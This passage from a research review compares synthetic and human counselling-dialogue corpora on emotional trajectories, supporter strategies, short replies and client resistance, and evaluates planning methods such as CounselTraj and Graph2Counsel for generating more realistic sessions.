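The synthetic chats may have a steadier tone partly because of what the clients talk about. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 infer 21 personal attributes from each conversation. It found evidence for about nine in both groups, but the attributes differed. It could estimate how depressed the person was in 86% of the synthetic chats and 27% of the human sessions. It could infer the person's sex in 25% of the synthetic chats and 86% of the human sessions, and their level of education in 28% and 60%. Human clients apparently talked more about the rest of their lives, while the synthetic ones kept to their symptoms. A client who mentions a daughter's graduation or an argument with a landlord brings a new feeling into the session, though Wang and colleagues didn't test whether such changes of subject raise volatility.

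### Where the two studies agree

Both studies found that synthetic help-seekers varied less in arousal than real ones, although in CACTUS the difference was modest and only six of the ten comparisons were significant. The agreement strengthens the finding somewhat because the studies used different generator models, prompts and human transcripts, and one used scripts while the other used separate agents. However, both studies used editions of the same lexicon and compared written text with transcripts of counselling sessions, which makes their agreement less convincing.

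Synthetic help-seekers in CACTUS sounded as pleasant on average as human ones, and their valence varied slightly more. Those in the 2026 chats sounded less pleasant, and their valence varied much less. Different instructions are a likely cause. CACTUS gave the model a negative thought and a plan for replacing it with a healthier one, so its help-seekers had both unpleasant and hopeful things to say. The 2026 prompt described someone who hadn't been feeling like themselves and set no outcome for the conversation. If so, developers can change how pleasant a synthetic help-seeker sounds by rewriting the prompt. Emotional movement seems harder to obtain by asking for it, since the 2026 prompt requested shifting moods and the help-seekers' valence still varied much less than that of human ones.

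## A comparison of ten counselling corpora

The two lexicon studies each examined one synthetic dataset, so a single model or prompt could have caused the flatness they found. Gong and colleagues applied one set of measures to ten corpora made in very different ways. Every synthetic corpus differed from human support chats, but not always in the same direction. The share of conversations that ended positively was 7% in one synthetic corpus and 88% in another, compared with 67% in the human chats.

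### Human, mixed and synthetic corpora

The corpora differ mainly in who wrote each side of the conversation:

- ESConv contains 1,300 chats between human help-seekers and human supporters.
- AnnoMI contains 133 demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. People performed them for training videos, and 23 of them show how not to do it.
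- PsyDial has 2,382 Chinese conversations based on real counselling sessions. GPT-4o rewrote every client turn to fit a different person's problem, taken from an online post, and a model then smoothed the counsellors' wording.
- CACTUS, the scripted CBT dataset, contributed a sample of 2,173 conversations.
- PsychEval has 2,798 Chinese sessions that GPT-5 wrote from 369 published case reports.
- SimPsyDial has 1,000 Chinese conversations between two copies of GPT-4.
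- PsyChain has 1,047 conversations written by a chain of cooperating model agents.

Gong and colleagues generated the other three corpora themselves, using GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to imitate a crisis text line. Zero-shot (1,200 conversations) uses script mode, and Dual Agent (190) uses separate agents. Baseline (660) contains earlier runs of both kinds without a set topic or length. They split Baseline in two for the analysis, which makes ten corpora to compare with ESConv, eight of them synthetic.

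The prompts for the paired agents told the help-seeker to open up reluctantly, doubt any suggestion and describe distress in a disorganized way. They told the supporter to "validate their feelings in a natural way", hold back advice at first and never talk about itself. The script-mode prompts adapted these instructions.

PsychEval's prompts required clients to show "non-linear" emotions, some mild resistance and one or two changes of subject in every session. Counsellors had to use Socratic questioning often and finish with a summary and homework. *PsychEval* (2026) presents the corpus as a way to train counselling models as well as test them, so any narrowness in it could pass directly to models trained on it.

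### How good a yardstick ESConv is

ESConv is the only corpus in the comparison made up of real, unstaged conversations between people, but its chats are not typical of human support. In *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) report that 425 of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters passed a training course on eight support strategies. Supporters had to choose one of these strategies before writing each message. This probably made their behaviour more varied by reminding them of options they might otherwise have forgotten.

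The help-seekers' average rating of the intensity of their distress, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell from 4.04 before the chat to 2.14 after it. Some of this improvement comes from selection, because the researchers' approval program normally required a drop of at least one point. It accepted 1,053 of the 1,342 chats that were complete and long enough. About a quarter of the help-seekers were also describing a past problem rather than a current one. ESConv therefore probably has a higher share of positive endings than unselected peer support, so a synthetic corpus with fewer of them isn't necessarily less realistic.

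*Empath* provides a second human reference, although Gong and colleagues' newer comparison doesn't include it. It covers 2,478 conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US charity whose trained volunteers answer text messages, all with Black texters discussing grief. About 71% ended positively, close to ESConv's 67%. The topic and population are narrow, and a different model labelled the emotions, so only large differences between the two sets of results are informative.

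### Turning labels into measures

Each of the 38 emotion labels that GPT-5.6 Luna could choose from has a fixed distress score:

distress = 1 − valence

Valence here runs from 0 to 1. Gratitude has a distress score of 0.08, anxiety 0.79 and fear 0.96. Labelling a turn "fear" instead of "anxiety" therefore adds 0.17 to its score, even though a reader might hardly notice the difference between the two emotions.

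Distress scores from three labelling models correlated at 0.81 to 0.85, so the results don't depend much on the choice of model. Gong and colleagues did not check the labels against human ones, but *Empath* compared a much smaller Llama model's labels with human ones on 493 utterances. That model chose the same label as the human annotators only 37% of the time, but it correctly sorted 84% of the utterances into positive, negative and neutral. Broad measures such as the share of positive endings are therefore probably more reliable than counts of particular feelings.

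ESConv's supporters labelled the strategies in their own turns, which provides a check on the automatic labels. According to *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning* (2022), the supporters marked 8.1% of their turns as reflecting feelings and 6.5% as restating. The automatic labeller marked 3.4% and 3.1%, so it seems to miss about half of the turns that use each strategy.

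It also gives each turn only one strategy. *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations* (2026) found that 17.7% of ESConv's supporter turns contain two or more. The problem may be worse for model-written turns, since models often restate, validate and advise in a single reply.

GPT-5.4 mini translated the Chinese corpora into English before the labelling, and Gong and colleagues warn that the translation may have reduced differences in feeling.

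The researchers used the labels to calculate four groups of measures: how emotions change from turn to turn, which strategies the supporter uses and how these relate to the help-seeker's emotions, when recovery occurs, and how much trajectories vary across a corpus.

### What the help-seekers feel

The most common labels differ between human and synthetic help-seekers. In ESConv, they are neutral (16.9% of turns), gratitude (9.6%), hopeful (7.7%), stress (7.4%) and disappointment (6.7%). In the synthetic corpora combined, they are self-doubt (14.0%), fear (10.2%), anxiety (8.4%), self-awareness (6.8%) and hopeful (6.7%).

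Gong and colleagues conclude from this that synthetic help-seekers have a narrower emotional range, but the label counts are better evidence that they have different feelings than that they have fewer. The five most common labels cover 48% of turns in ESConv and 46% in the synthetic corpora, so by this count the synthetic turns are spread about as widely. Pooling the eight synthetic corpora could hide narrowness within each one. However, ESConv isn't a fixed standard for comparison, since the top five labels cover 67% of turns among the Crisis Text Line texters, and "hopeless" alone covers 25%.

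Human help-seekers are often neutral, presumably because they answer factual questions or just say "ok", while many synthetic ones express a feeling in nearly every turn. Human help-seekers also thank their supporters a lot. Gratitude is more prominent in ESConv than in the synthetic corpora, although effusive thanks may be typical of some synthetic datasets.

### Too steady, or too changeable

This table gives the main results. The sentiment change rate is the share of consecutive pairs of help-seeker turns in which sentiment switches between positive, neutral and negative, averaged over conversations. Trajectory diversity is the average distance between pairs of distress curves.

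| Corpus | Sentiment change rate | Positive endings | Trajectory diversity | Strategy coupling (bits) | Emotion coupling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 0.386 | 67.3% | 1.08 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | 0.407 | 27.7% | 0.93 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | 0.335 | 56.9% | 0.96 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | 0.211 | 78.2% | 0.91 | 0.040 | 0.009 |
| PsychEval | 0.508 | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
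| SimPsyDial | 0.330 | 84.2% | 1.01 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | 0.220 | 88.2% | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Baseline, agents | 0.064 | 7.2% | 0.58 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Baseline, script | 0.135 | 48.3% | 0.71 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Dual Agent | 0.121 | 19.5% | 0.73 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Zero-shot | 0.242 | 60.8% | 0.81 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

Sentiment changes less often in seven of the eight synthetic corpora than in ESConv. In the Baseline conversations between agents, 57% of help-seekers never change sentiment, compared with 0.8% in ESConv. PsychEval, the exception, has more changes than any human corpus, probably because its prompt required them.

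The gap between human and synthetic rates of sentiment change narrows when the analysis leaves out the neutral category. A human help-seeker who types "ok" between two sad messages adds two changes of sentiment without feeling any different, so some of ESConv's high rate of change comes from short neutral replies.

The endings also reflect the instructions. SimPsyDial's supporter had to ask the client near the end to sum up any improvement, and 84% of its conversations finish positively. Gong and colleagues' help-seeker agent was told to doubt suggestions and stay with the emotion, and few of its conversations finish well. The agents also failed to recognize natural stopping points and often continued to the limit. A developer who looked only at PsyChain would conclude that synthetic help-seekers are too cheerful by the end, while Baseline alone might suggest that they can't be consoled.

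### Mode collapse in the course of a conversation

Conversation length doesn't explain why the synthetic corpora have less varied trajectories than ESConv, since PsyDial has some of the longest conversations and ranks third for diversity.

To see what the lost variety consisted of, Gong and colleagues sorted all the distress curves into five typical paths. ESConv uses all five:

| Path | ESConv | CACTUS | PsychEval | PsyChain | Baseline, agents | Zero-shot |
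|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early resolution | 30% | 25% | 8% | 2% | 1% | 13% |
| Late recovery | 27% | 34% | 10% | 17% | 2% | 18% |
| Persistent moderate distress | 16% | 2% | 56% | 1% | 0% | 4% |
| Steady decline from high distress | 15% | 27% | 14% | 57% | 4% | 45% |
| Unresolved high distress | 12% | 12% | 12% | 22% | 93% | 20% |

Several of the synthetic corpora mostly repeat one path, which Gong and colleagues call trajectory-level mode collapse. This can happen even when the wording and labels vary. The Baseline conversations have the least varied trajectories of all, yet their emotion and strategy labels vary a good deal between conversations. Generating more conversations with the same procedure would add new details and feelings, but mostly along the same path.

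PsychEval's result partly reflects how the researchers divided the data. They analysed each session as a separate conversation, but PsychEval's treatments run for six to ten sessions and the client is supposed to improve gradually across them, so moderate distress at the end of a second session isn't unrealistic.

AnnoMI, the human-performed corpus, is also narrow. In 64% of its sessions, the client falls into the persistent-moderate-distress group, and its trajectory diversity is lower than SimPsyDial's. Many of its clients come to discuss habits such as drinking and aren't in acute distress when they arrive. A conversation's subject and purpose can narrow its emotional course even when both speakers are human. But real crisis support can be varied. The Crisis Text Line conversations are all about grief, yet they divide almost evenly between five paths, with 19% to 22% on each.

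Changing the topic did little to diversify the synthetic trajectories. In the Zero-shot corpus, specifying a topic or asking for a longer conversation changed the overall fall in distress by only about 0.03. The generator model mattered much more. GPT-4o's help-seekers started less distressed than the other two models' and improved about twice as much. This supports the suspicion that the long lists of subjects in SODA and ExTES don't guarantee varied emotion. It also suggests that mixing generator models may help more than adding scenarios, though it may not help much, since Zero-shot already mixes three models and still falls well short of ESConv.

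### Supporters who are narrow in different ways

The supporters show most clearly that narrowness is general while its content is not. A useful summary is strategy evenness, which is the entropy of the strategy shares divided by its maximum:

J = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 8

Here pₖ is the share of supporter turns that use strategy k. J is 1 if a corpus uses all eight strategies equally and 0 if it uses only one. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published shares.

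| Corpus | Questions | Affirmation | Suggestions | Self-disclosure | Two commonest strategies | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | 23.8% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 11.9% | 43.8% | 0.89 |
| PsyDial | 25.0% | 27.5% | 8.6% | 1.2% | 52.5% | 0.87 |
| Crisis Text Line | 24.3% | 37.4% | 12.1% | 0.6% | 61.7% | 0.81 |
| AnnoMI | 20.6% | 17.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 61.5% | 0.77 |
| CACTUS | 26.2% | 25.2% | 32.5% | 0.0% | 58.7% | 0.73 |
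| Zero-shot | 14.1% | 50.1% | 17.9% | 1.8% | 68.0% | 0.73 |
| SimPsyDial | 17.6% | 17.1% | 49.0% | 0.1% | 66.6% | 0.69 |
| PsyChain | 7.4% | 23.8% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 71.2% | 0.68 |
| Dual Agent | 4.7% | 47.5% | 38.2% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 0.58 |
| PsychEval | 47.4% | 2.0% | 46.6% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.47 |

Affirmation, the strategy closest to validation, takes up 44% to 50% of supporter turns in the corpora that Gong and colleagues generated with validation-focused prompts, including both halves of Baseline. In PsychEval, whose counsellors are the least varied of all, it takes up 2%, while questions and suggestions together account for 94%. Giving suggestions is the most common strategy in SimPsyDial and PsyChain. Qiu and Lan had instructed SimPsyDial's supporter to avoid empathy, restatement and affirmation early in the conversation. So a narrow synthetic supporter isn't always warm and validating,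 and the prompt strongly influences which kind a developer gets.

PsychEval's 2% may be too low because each turn gets only one label. A counsellor who says "That sounds exhausting. What went through your mind?" both acknowledges a feeling and asks a question, but the labeller has to choose one. Some turns labelled as questions may therefore also contain validation. Counting it would reduce the difference from the other corpora, but is unlikely to eliminate a gap of more than 40 percentage points.

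The choice of human reference changes the size of the gap. ESConv's supporters talk about themselves in 12% of turns, which professionals and crisis volunteers hardly ever do, and without this self-disclosure the corpus's evenness is lower. But PsyDial, whose strategies come from professional counsellors, has an evenness of 0.87 with almost no self-disclosure, so human counselling can be varied within professional norms. Crisis Text Line is the fairest comparison for the corpora that imitate a crisis line. Its volunteers use affirmation in 37% of turns, so Zero-shot's 50% looks like an exaggeration of a real pattern.

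AnnoMI again complicates the comparison. *EmoDynamiX* (2024) describes AnnoMI's strategies as "very unbalanced", and their evenness of 0.77 is slightly below the 0.78 of the scripted Baseline conversations. Most of the imbalance comes from the category "Others", which covers 41% of the supporter's turns and probably includes many spoken acknowledgements such as "right" and "okay".

### What coupling measures

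In good support, what one person says should make a difference to how the other feels. Coupling measures whether the supporter's move helps to predict the help-seeker's next emotional state, once the present state is known. Gong and colleagues calculate it as conditional mutual information:

I(Z; Y | X) = Σ p(x, z, y) · log₂ [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) ]

X is the help-seeker's present state (low, medium or high distress), Z is the label of the supporter's turn, and Y is the help-seeker's next state. The sum runs over all combinations of the three. The fraction compares predictions of the next state made with and without the supporter's move. If the move makes no difference, the fraction is 1, so its logarithm and the coupling are both 0.

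Suppose that all help-seekers are highly distressed and that supporters ask a question half the time and make a suggestion the other half. Suppose also that 10% of help-seekers move to low distress after a question and 30% after a suggestion, while the rest stay highly distressed. The coupling is then 0.047 bits, slightly more than ESConv's 0.039. If the figures were 15% and 25%, it would be 0.011 bits, about the same as AnnoMI's. Couplings this small can correspond to differences that a counsellor would care about.

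The coupling estimate needs two corrections. In a limited sample, even meaningless labels seem to predict something by luck, so the researchers shuffle the supporter's labels among turns with the same present state, recalculate the coupling many times, and subtract the average. Suggestions and relief also both tend to come late in a conversation, so they would be correlated even if the two speakers ignored each other. To remove this effect, the researchers shuffle labels only among turns in the same fifth of the conversation.

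The comparison measures coupling separately for the supporter's strategy and for the emotion label of the supporter's turn. Emotion coupling is significantly weaker than ESConv's in all eight synthetic corpora. Strategy coupling is weaker in six, while CACTUS (0.040) and PsychEval (0.034) come close to the human level.

Gong and colleagues attribute those two exceptions to joint authorship, since one model wrote both sides and followed a plan. This is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and joint authorship alone can't explain the exceptions, because one model also wrote both sides of the Zero-shot conversations, whose strategy coupling is only 0.014. The detailed plans behind CACTUS and PsychEval may explain the difference.

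Low coupling is also hard to interpret, because coupling can't exceed the uncertainty about the help-seeker's next state. If a help-seeker is always highly distressed, the next state is certain and coupling is zero. The very low figures for Baseline and Dual Agent may therefore reflect only that their help-seekers rarely change, which was already known. Dividing coupling by the remaining uncertainty would separate weak coupling from lack of change, but the paper doesn't report this ratio.

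AnnoMI is a further reason for doubt, because people performed both roles and its strategy coupling is still lower than Zero-shot's. PsyDial, which uses real counsellor turns, matches ESConv on emotion coupling. Those turns might explain the match, but so could the way the corpus was made, because GPT-4o could see the counsellor's later turns when it wrote each client turn. The emotion coupling result is consistent enough across eight synthetic corpora to take seriously, though it depends on a single corpus of unstaged human conversations.

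A simpler measure gives a similar result. In ESConv, 45% of affirming turns are followed by lower distress, compared with 36% to 39% in the corpora that Gong and colleagues generated. Supporters in the generated corpora offer affirmation more than twice as often as those in ESConv, but each instance seems less likely to reduce distress.

### Asking for better conversations

If prompts shape these corpora so strongly, better prompts might repair them. Gong and colleagues tested this in script mode. For each problem, they had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with extra instructions. One added instruction was that the help-seeker shouldn't recover merely because the conversation was nearing its end. Another varied the starting conditions, such as whether the help-seeker's problem could be solved in one conversation. Others were for the supporter to use a more balanced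 mix of strategies and for the help-seeker to react in ways that fitted the supporter's last message.

They then repeated the tests with three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each cell shows the result before and after the extra instructions:

| Measure | ESConv | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
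| Positive endings | 67.3% | 53 → 58% | 70 → 71% | 64 → 71% | 44 → 51% |
| Point where recovery starts (0 = start, 1 = end) | 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.52 → 0.49 |
| Share of relief in the last fifth | 0.50 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 0.64 → 0.51 | 0.62 → 0.52 |
| Distance from ESConv's mix of paths | 0 | 0.083 → 0.041 | 0.534 → 0.497 | 0.304 → 0.197 | 0.348 → 0.265 |
| Strategy evenness | 0.89 | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.73 | 0.65 → 0.71 |
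| Strategy coupling (bits) | 0.039 | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.011 → 0.008 |
| Emotion coupling (bits) | 0.019 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.001 → 0.002 | 0.005 → 0.002 | 0.009 → 0.008 |

The instructions made relief less bunched or less premature in all four models' conversations and moved the mix of paths closer to ESConv's. However, GPT-6.1 Sol's help-seekers had started to recover at about the same point as human ones before the instructions were added, and afterwards they recovered too early. Some of the gains are also small for samples of this size, and GPT-4o's extra five points of positive endings could easily be due to chance.

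Strategy evenness and coupling changed little. None of the three newer models closed as much as 15% of the gap in either kind of coupling. They also weren't consistently more human than GPT-4o to begin with. They used strategies slightly more evenly, but their mix of emotional paths was much further from ESConv's.

The paper makes the gap in strategies look larger than it is. It gives the "top-2 strategy share" as 79.8% for GPT-4o and 34.6% for ESConv, but ESConv's two most common strategies add up to 43.8% in its published shares. The 34.6% matches ESConv's combined share for affirmation and suggestions, the two strategies GPT-4o uses most, so it seems to measure how often humans use those two. With the corrected figure, the gap shrinks from 45 percentage points to 36, which is still large.

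A similar objection applies to relief per turn. Distress fell by an average of 0.041 after each supporter turn in ESConv and by 0.009 in GPT-4o's conversations, with or without the extra instructions. But ESConv's chats average about 30 messages, and the base prompt asked for 60 to 80. The same total relief spread over twice as many turns would be half as large per turn. Length could therefore account for about half of the difference, but probably not all of it.

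The failed instructions were also weaker tests than they might appear. The request for balance listed six strategies and left out self-disclosure and "Others", so even a model that used those six equally would score 0.86, below ESConv. The researchers added the request straight after an existing instruction to validate the help-seeker's feelings, which they left in place. The instruction meant to improve coupling concerned the supporter's emotional tone and didn't mention strategies, so the researchers never directly asked for stronger strategy coupling.

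The experiment shows that adding a paragraph to a validation-focused prompt doesn't produce a varied supporter, but a different prompt might. PsychEval's very different instructions almost eliminated affirmation, although they replaced it with another narrow routine. Zhan and colleagues had more success in reducing repetition with a prompt that listed the tactics already used and was updated before each reply. Gong and colleagues gave their instructions only once, before the model wrote the entire conversation. They did not test turn-by-turn instructions with separate agents, the obvious next experiment.

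## Short replies, resistance and dialogues planned in advance

Human support conversations contain many very short turns, such as a counsellor's "I see" or a client's "yeah". Synthetic dialogue has hardly any of these, and its help-seekers seldom object to anything. In Gong and colleagues' tests, adding instructions to the prompt did little to vary the supporters, so three teams have given the generator model more structure before it starts writing. Two plan the sequence of moves, and the third starts from a graph of the client's difficulties.

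### Minimal responses in seven datasets

In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) counted minimal responses in English, Chinese and Japanese counselling datasets. A minimal response is a brief counsellor turn that acknowledges the client and leaves them free to go on, without asking a question, giving advice or changing the subject. It can be a listening signal such as "uh-huh", called a backchannel, or a short empathic remark such as "that sounds difficult". Counselling textbooks teach these replies as a basic skill.

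To find them, a program selected counsellor turns of up to ten English words, or 15 Chinese or Japanese characters, that the client followed with more than a word or two. Keyword lists removed questions, suggestions, thanks and greetings. GPT-5.4 mini then labelled each remaining turn in context. Qi manually checked labels from the human datasets and confirmed more than 94% of them in every category.

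| Dataset | Origin | Counsellor turns | Minimal responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnnoMI (English) | Performed sessions, transcribed speech | 4,859 | 1,005 | 20.7% |
| KokoroChat (Japanese) | Typed role-play between trained counsellors | 237,735 | 11,302 | 4.8% |
| PsyDial (Chinese) | Typed sessions with rewritten client turns | 90,031 | 3,639 | 4.0% |
| SmileChat (Chinese) | Synthetic | 309,698 | 69 | 0.02% |
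| CACTUS (English) | Synthetic | 491,304 | 3 | under 0.01% |
| PsyDTCorpus (Chinese) | Synthetic | 86,054 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| CPsyCounD (Chinese) | Synthetic | 24,220 | 1 | under 0.01% |

AnnoMI sets too high a standard for written dialogue because its transcripts include the "mm-hm" people murmur while listening. The two typed collections are a fairer comparison, and minimal responses make up 4% to 5% of their turns. Labelling errors can't explain the gap between these and the synthetic dialogues. Only 225 of more than 900,000 synthetic turns passed the first filter, so the share would be tiny even if all of them were minimal responses.

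Without short replies such as "mm", a conversation loses emotional range as well as rhythm. A supporter can use "mm" to respond to a feeling without naming it, approving of it or trying to change it.

### Whether models choose a short reply

Qi then asked models for the next reply at 883 moments when a human counsellor had given a minimal response. One prompt was a simple request for a counsellor's response. The other included examples and an instruction to prefer a minimal response while the client was still describing feelings or experiences.

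| Model | Language | Minimal responses, plain prompt | Minimal responses, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Chinese | 0% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | Japanese | 0% | 82% |
| Qwen3 8B | Chinese | 0% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B | Japanese | 3% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B | English | 0% | 95% |

Qi concludes that strong models can write minimal responses but struggle to tell when one is appropriate. The first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish with this test. A human had chosen a minimal response at every point tested, so a model that always answered "mm" would have scored 100%. A fuller reply also isn't wrong just because one counsellor preferred a short one. The test does show what models do by default, which is what matters when a developer prompts them for thousands of conversations.

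Two counselling models trained on synthetic data, SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, gave minimal responses 0% and 0.4% of the time. General models hardly ever gave them either, so these rates reveal little about the effect of the training. Training on human data clearly had an effect. After Qi fine-tuned the Swallow model on KokoroChat, excluding the conversations used to build the test, its rate of minimal responses rose from 3% to 83%. A similar model trained on PsyDial reached only 13%.

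### Why automatic judges prefer fuller replies

Two small models from OpenAI and Google graded every reply for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, using a rubric from earlier research with a maximum average of 2.25. In Chinese, GPT-5.4's replies to the plain prompt averaged 132 characters and scored 2.23, while the human counsellors' replies averaged five characters and scored 0.46. But the same two models rated GPT-5.4's replies as far more likely to interrupt the client (3.62 versus 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 5). Across all 17 combinations of dataset and writer, the quality and interruption scores had a correlation of 0.89.

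Some of this follows from the rubric, since a reply like "mm" can't score well for comprehensiveness. But the judges also gave the human replies, which came from actual counselling, 0.59 out of 3 for authenticity, and gave GPT-5.4's replies 2.97. The judges saw all the replies to the same point in a conversation together, which probably made the short ones look emptier.

A developer who used such a rubric to filter individual replies would throw out most minimal responses. A filter that grades whole conversations, like the one for CACTUS, might remove fewer of them. Qi didn't ask clients or counselling experts to rate the replies. Qi also warns that a counsellor who keeps saying "Hmm" can seem mechanical or irritating, so the aim would be to restore an occasional short reply where it fits.

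### Help-seekers who rarely object

Qi and Inaba (2026), in *CounselTraj*, examined the client's side of the same seven datasets. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave each client turn one of 14 labels for what the turn does. These are the shares for the acts that differ most or matter most here:

| Client act | KokoroChat | AnnoMI | PsyDial | PsyDTCorpus | SmileChat | CPsyCounD | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
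| Brief answer | 16.5% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Backchannel | 8.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hesitation | 1.6% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| Resistance | 1.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Request for advice | 1.3% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% | 0.4% |
| Positive emotion | 2.7% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 5.3% |

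Brief answers and backchannels account for about a quarter of the client turns in KokoroChat and AnnoMI, and at most 3% in the synthetic datasets. Synthetic clients also tend to say most at the start and less as the session goes on, whereas clients in KokoroChat open up gradually. PsyDial, whose client turns were rewritten, resembles the synthetic datasets in having almost no short client replies, although some of the counsellors' short replies remain.

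Qi and Inaba describe synthetic clients as overly cooperative, and the resistance figures support this. Clients in KokoroChat resist about once every two sessions on average, while those in the three Chinese synthetic datasets resist at most once every 55 sessions. CACTUS is a partial exception. Its clients resist about once every eight sessions, hesitate more than KokoroChat's, and rarely ask for advice, perhaps because Lee and colleagues gave some of them negative attitudes.

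The evidence for excessive positivity is weaker than the table makes it look. The share of client turns that express positive emotion is four times as high in SmileChat as in KokoroChat, but SmileChat's clients also have about a quarter as many turns. Each conversation therefore contains a similar number of these expressions, roughly 1.3 in SmileChat and 1.2 in KokoroChat. Much of the difference in share may come from SmileChat's shorter conversations.

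KokoroChat and AnnoMI both consist of role-play, and real clients could resist more than the people playing them. The labels are also uncertain, since Gemini and human annotators agreed only moderately (about 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement). Resistance is rare, so a few labeling errors can change its measured rate.

### Planning both speakers' acts

Qi and Inaba propose a remedy, also named CounselTraj, that expands short synthetic dialogues into full sessions. They labelled the acts in 1,006 KokoroChat sessions and used a model to condense each one into a short Chinese dialogue in the style of existing synthetic data. They then trained Qwen3 8B to predict the long sequence of acts from the short dialogue. Given a new short dialogue, this planner plans both speakers' acts for a whole session. A second model writes the session and may depart from the plan where following it would sound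 unnatural.

At each step, the planner scores the acts available to the next speaker:

score = 4.0·M + 0.08·S + 0.12·T + 0.01·G + 1.18·C + 0.50·P − 1.85·R + 0.52·N

M is the trained model's score for the act. S reflects how common the act is in KokoroChat at that stage, T how common it is after the previous act, and G how common it is overall. C and P are hand-written rules about the dialogue's content and the phase of the session. R penalizes repetition, and N rewards acts that haven't appeared recently. The planner picks the highest-scoring act if it is clearly ahead, and otherwise picks at random from the top few.

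The acts include resistance, hesitation and backchannels, so a plan can specify these turns, which synthetic dialogue lacks. But the method also steers sessions towards a positive ending. Late in the session, P favours positive emotion, agreement and thanks from the client, and every plan ends with the client thanking the counsellor. Every training session received a high feedback score from the person playing the client, so the planner has no examples of a session that left someone dissatisfied.

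Qi and Inaba tested the plans by having two models score six versions of 600 dialogues from 0 to 5. The originals averaged 2.36, and simply asking a model to lengthen them raised the average only to 2.43. The average was 3.61 with plans that a model wrote from a prompt, 3.87 when the model was also given examples from KokoroChat, and 4.24 with CounselTraj's plans. Dialogues written with a plan made for an unrelated dialogue still averaged 3.41, so more than half of the gain came from having any such plan, whether or not it suited the client.

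The judges based these scores on completeness, the counsellor's interventions, and the client's "engagement and collaboration", not on emotional range. The engagement criterion may favour agreeable clients. Qi's results on short replies are another reason to be wary of model judges. Three psychology students also preferred the expanded dialogues to the originals in 71% to 76% of comparisons. The expanded dialogues won 28% of comparisons with counselling dialogues from professional books, lost 46%, and tied the rest.

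All 600 plans were different, but this is easy to achieve with sequences this long. A better sign is that their mix of acts was close to KokoroChat's and slightly more even. When Gemini labelled the finished dialogues, only 57.7% of their acts matched the plan in the right order. Some of those matches would occur by chance, since both sequences are long and made up of common acts. The figure also doesn't show which acts were changed, so it could be the same whether the writer had changed acts at random or had turned the refusals into polite agreement.

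Qi and Inaba used the method to produce 10,964 dialogues averaging 87 turns and fine-tuned a model on them. The model scored 4.70 out of 5 in conversations with simulated clients, compared with 3.82 for SoulChat2.0, the best of nine older counselling models. Its base model was also newer than SoulChat2.0's, so the new data may not be the only reason for the higher score.

CounselTraj could widen that range because it plans the client's actions as well as the counsellor's. So far, the evidence that it produces longer sessions with a more human order of acts is stronger than the evidence that it widens the range. There is better evidence that Heo and colleagues' simulator, which learned from blunt and hostile Reddit users, produces resistance.

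### A graph of the client's difficulties

*Graph2Counsel* (Mandal, Arnaout and colleagues, 2026) plans the client's psychology and leaves the order of moves to the writer. It starts from a client psychological graph, whose nodes are habits of thought, feeling and behaviour and whose arrows show which of these strengthen or weaken others. For example, fear of judgment might increase overthinking, while mindfulness reduces it.

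The researchers had 76 graphs from real therapy sessions with six patients. A model used each graph to invent ten clients. For example, difficulty adapting to new roles became a chef's trouble in a new restaurant and a widowed father's struggle to balance work and family. For each of the 760 clients, GPT-4o received the graph, the client's profile and a list of techniques from the original session, and wrote one dialogue. The prompt also warned against common faults, because early versions had produced overly agreeable clients and hurried counsellors.

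Four clinical psychologists, all co-authors of the paper, ranked these dialogues against three other synthetic datasets. They compared sets of four dialogues about similar problems, and two psychologists judged each set. The table gives the average rank, with 1 as the best:

| Dataset | Specific detail | Counsellor's competence | Authenticity | Natural flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph2Counsel | 1.79 | 1.67 | 1.43 | 1.48 |
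| SQPsychConv | 1.84 | 1.97 | 2.37 | 2.53 |
| CACTUS | 2.41 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| MAGneT | 3.97 | 3.98 | 3.99 | 3.99 |

SQPsychConv builds its dialogues from questionnaires that real clients filled in. MAGneT uses the same invented clients as CACTUS but has several agents write the counsellor's part. Psychologists rated Graph2Counsel highest on every measure, though only narrowly for detail. They agreed fairly well (0.70, where 1 is perfect), but as co-authors they had an interest in the outcome.

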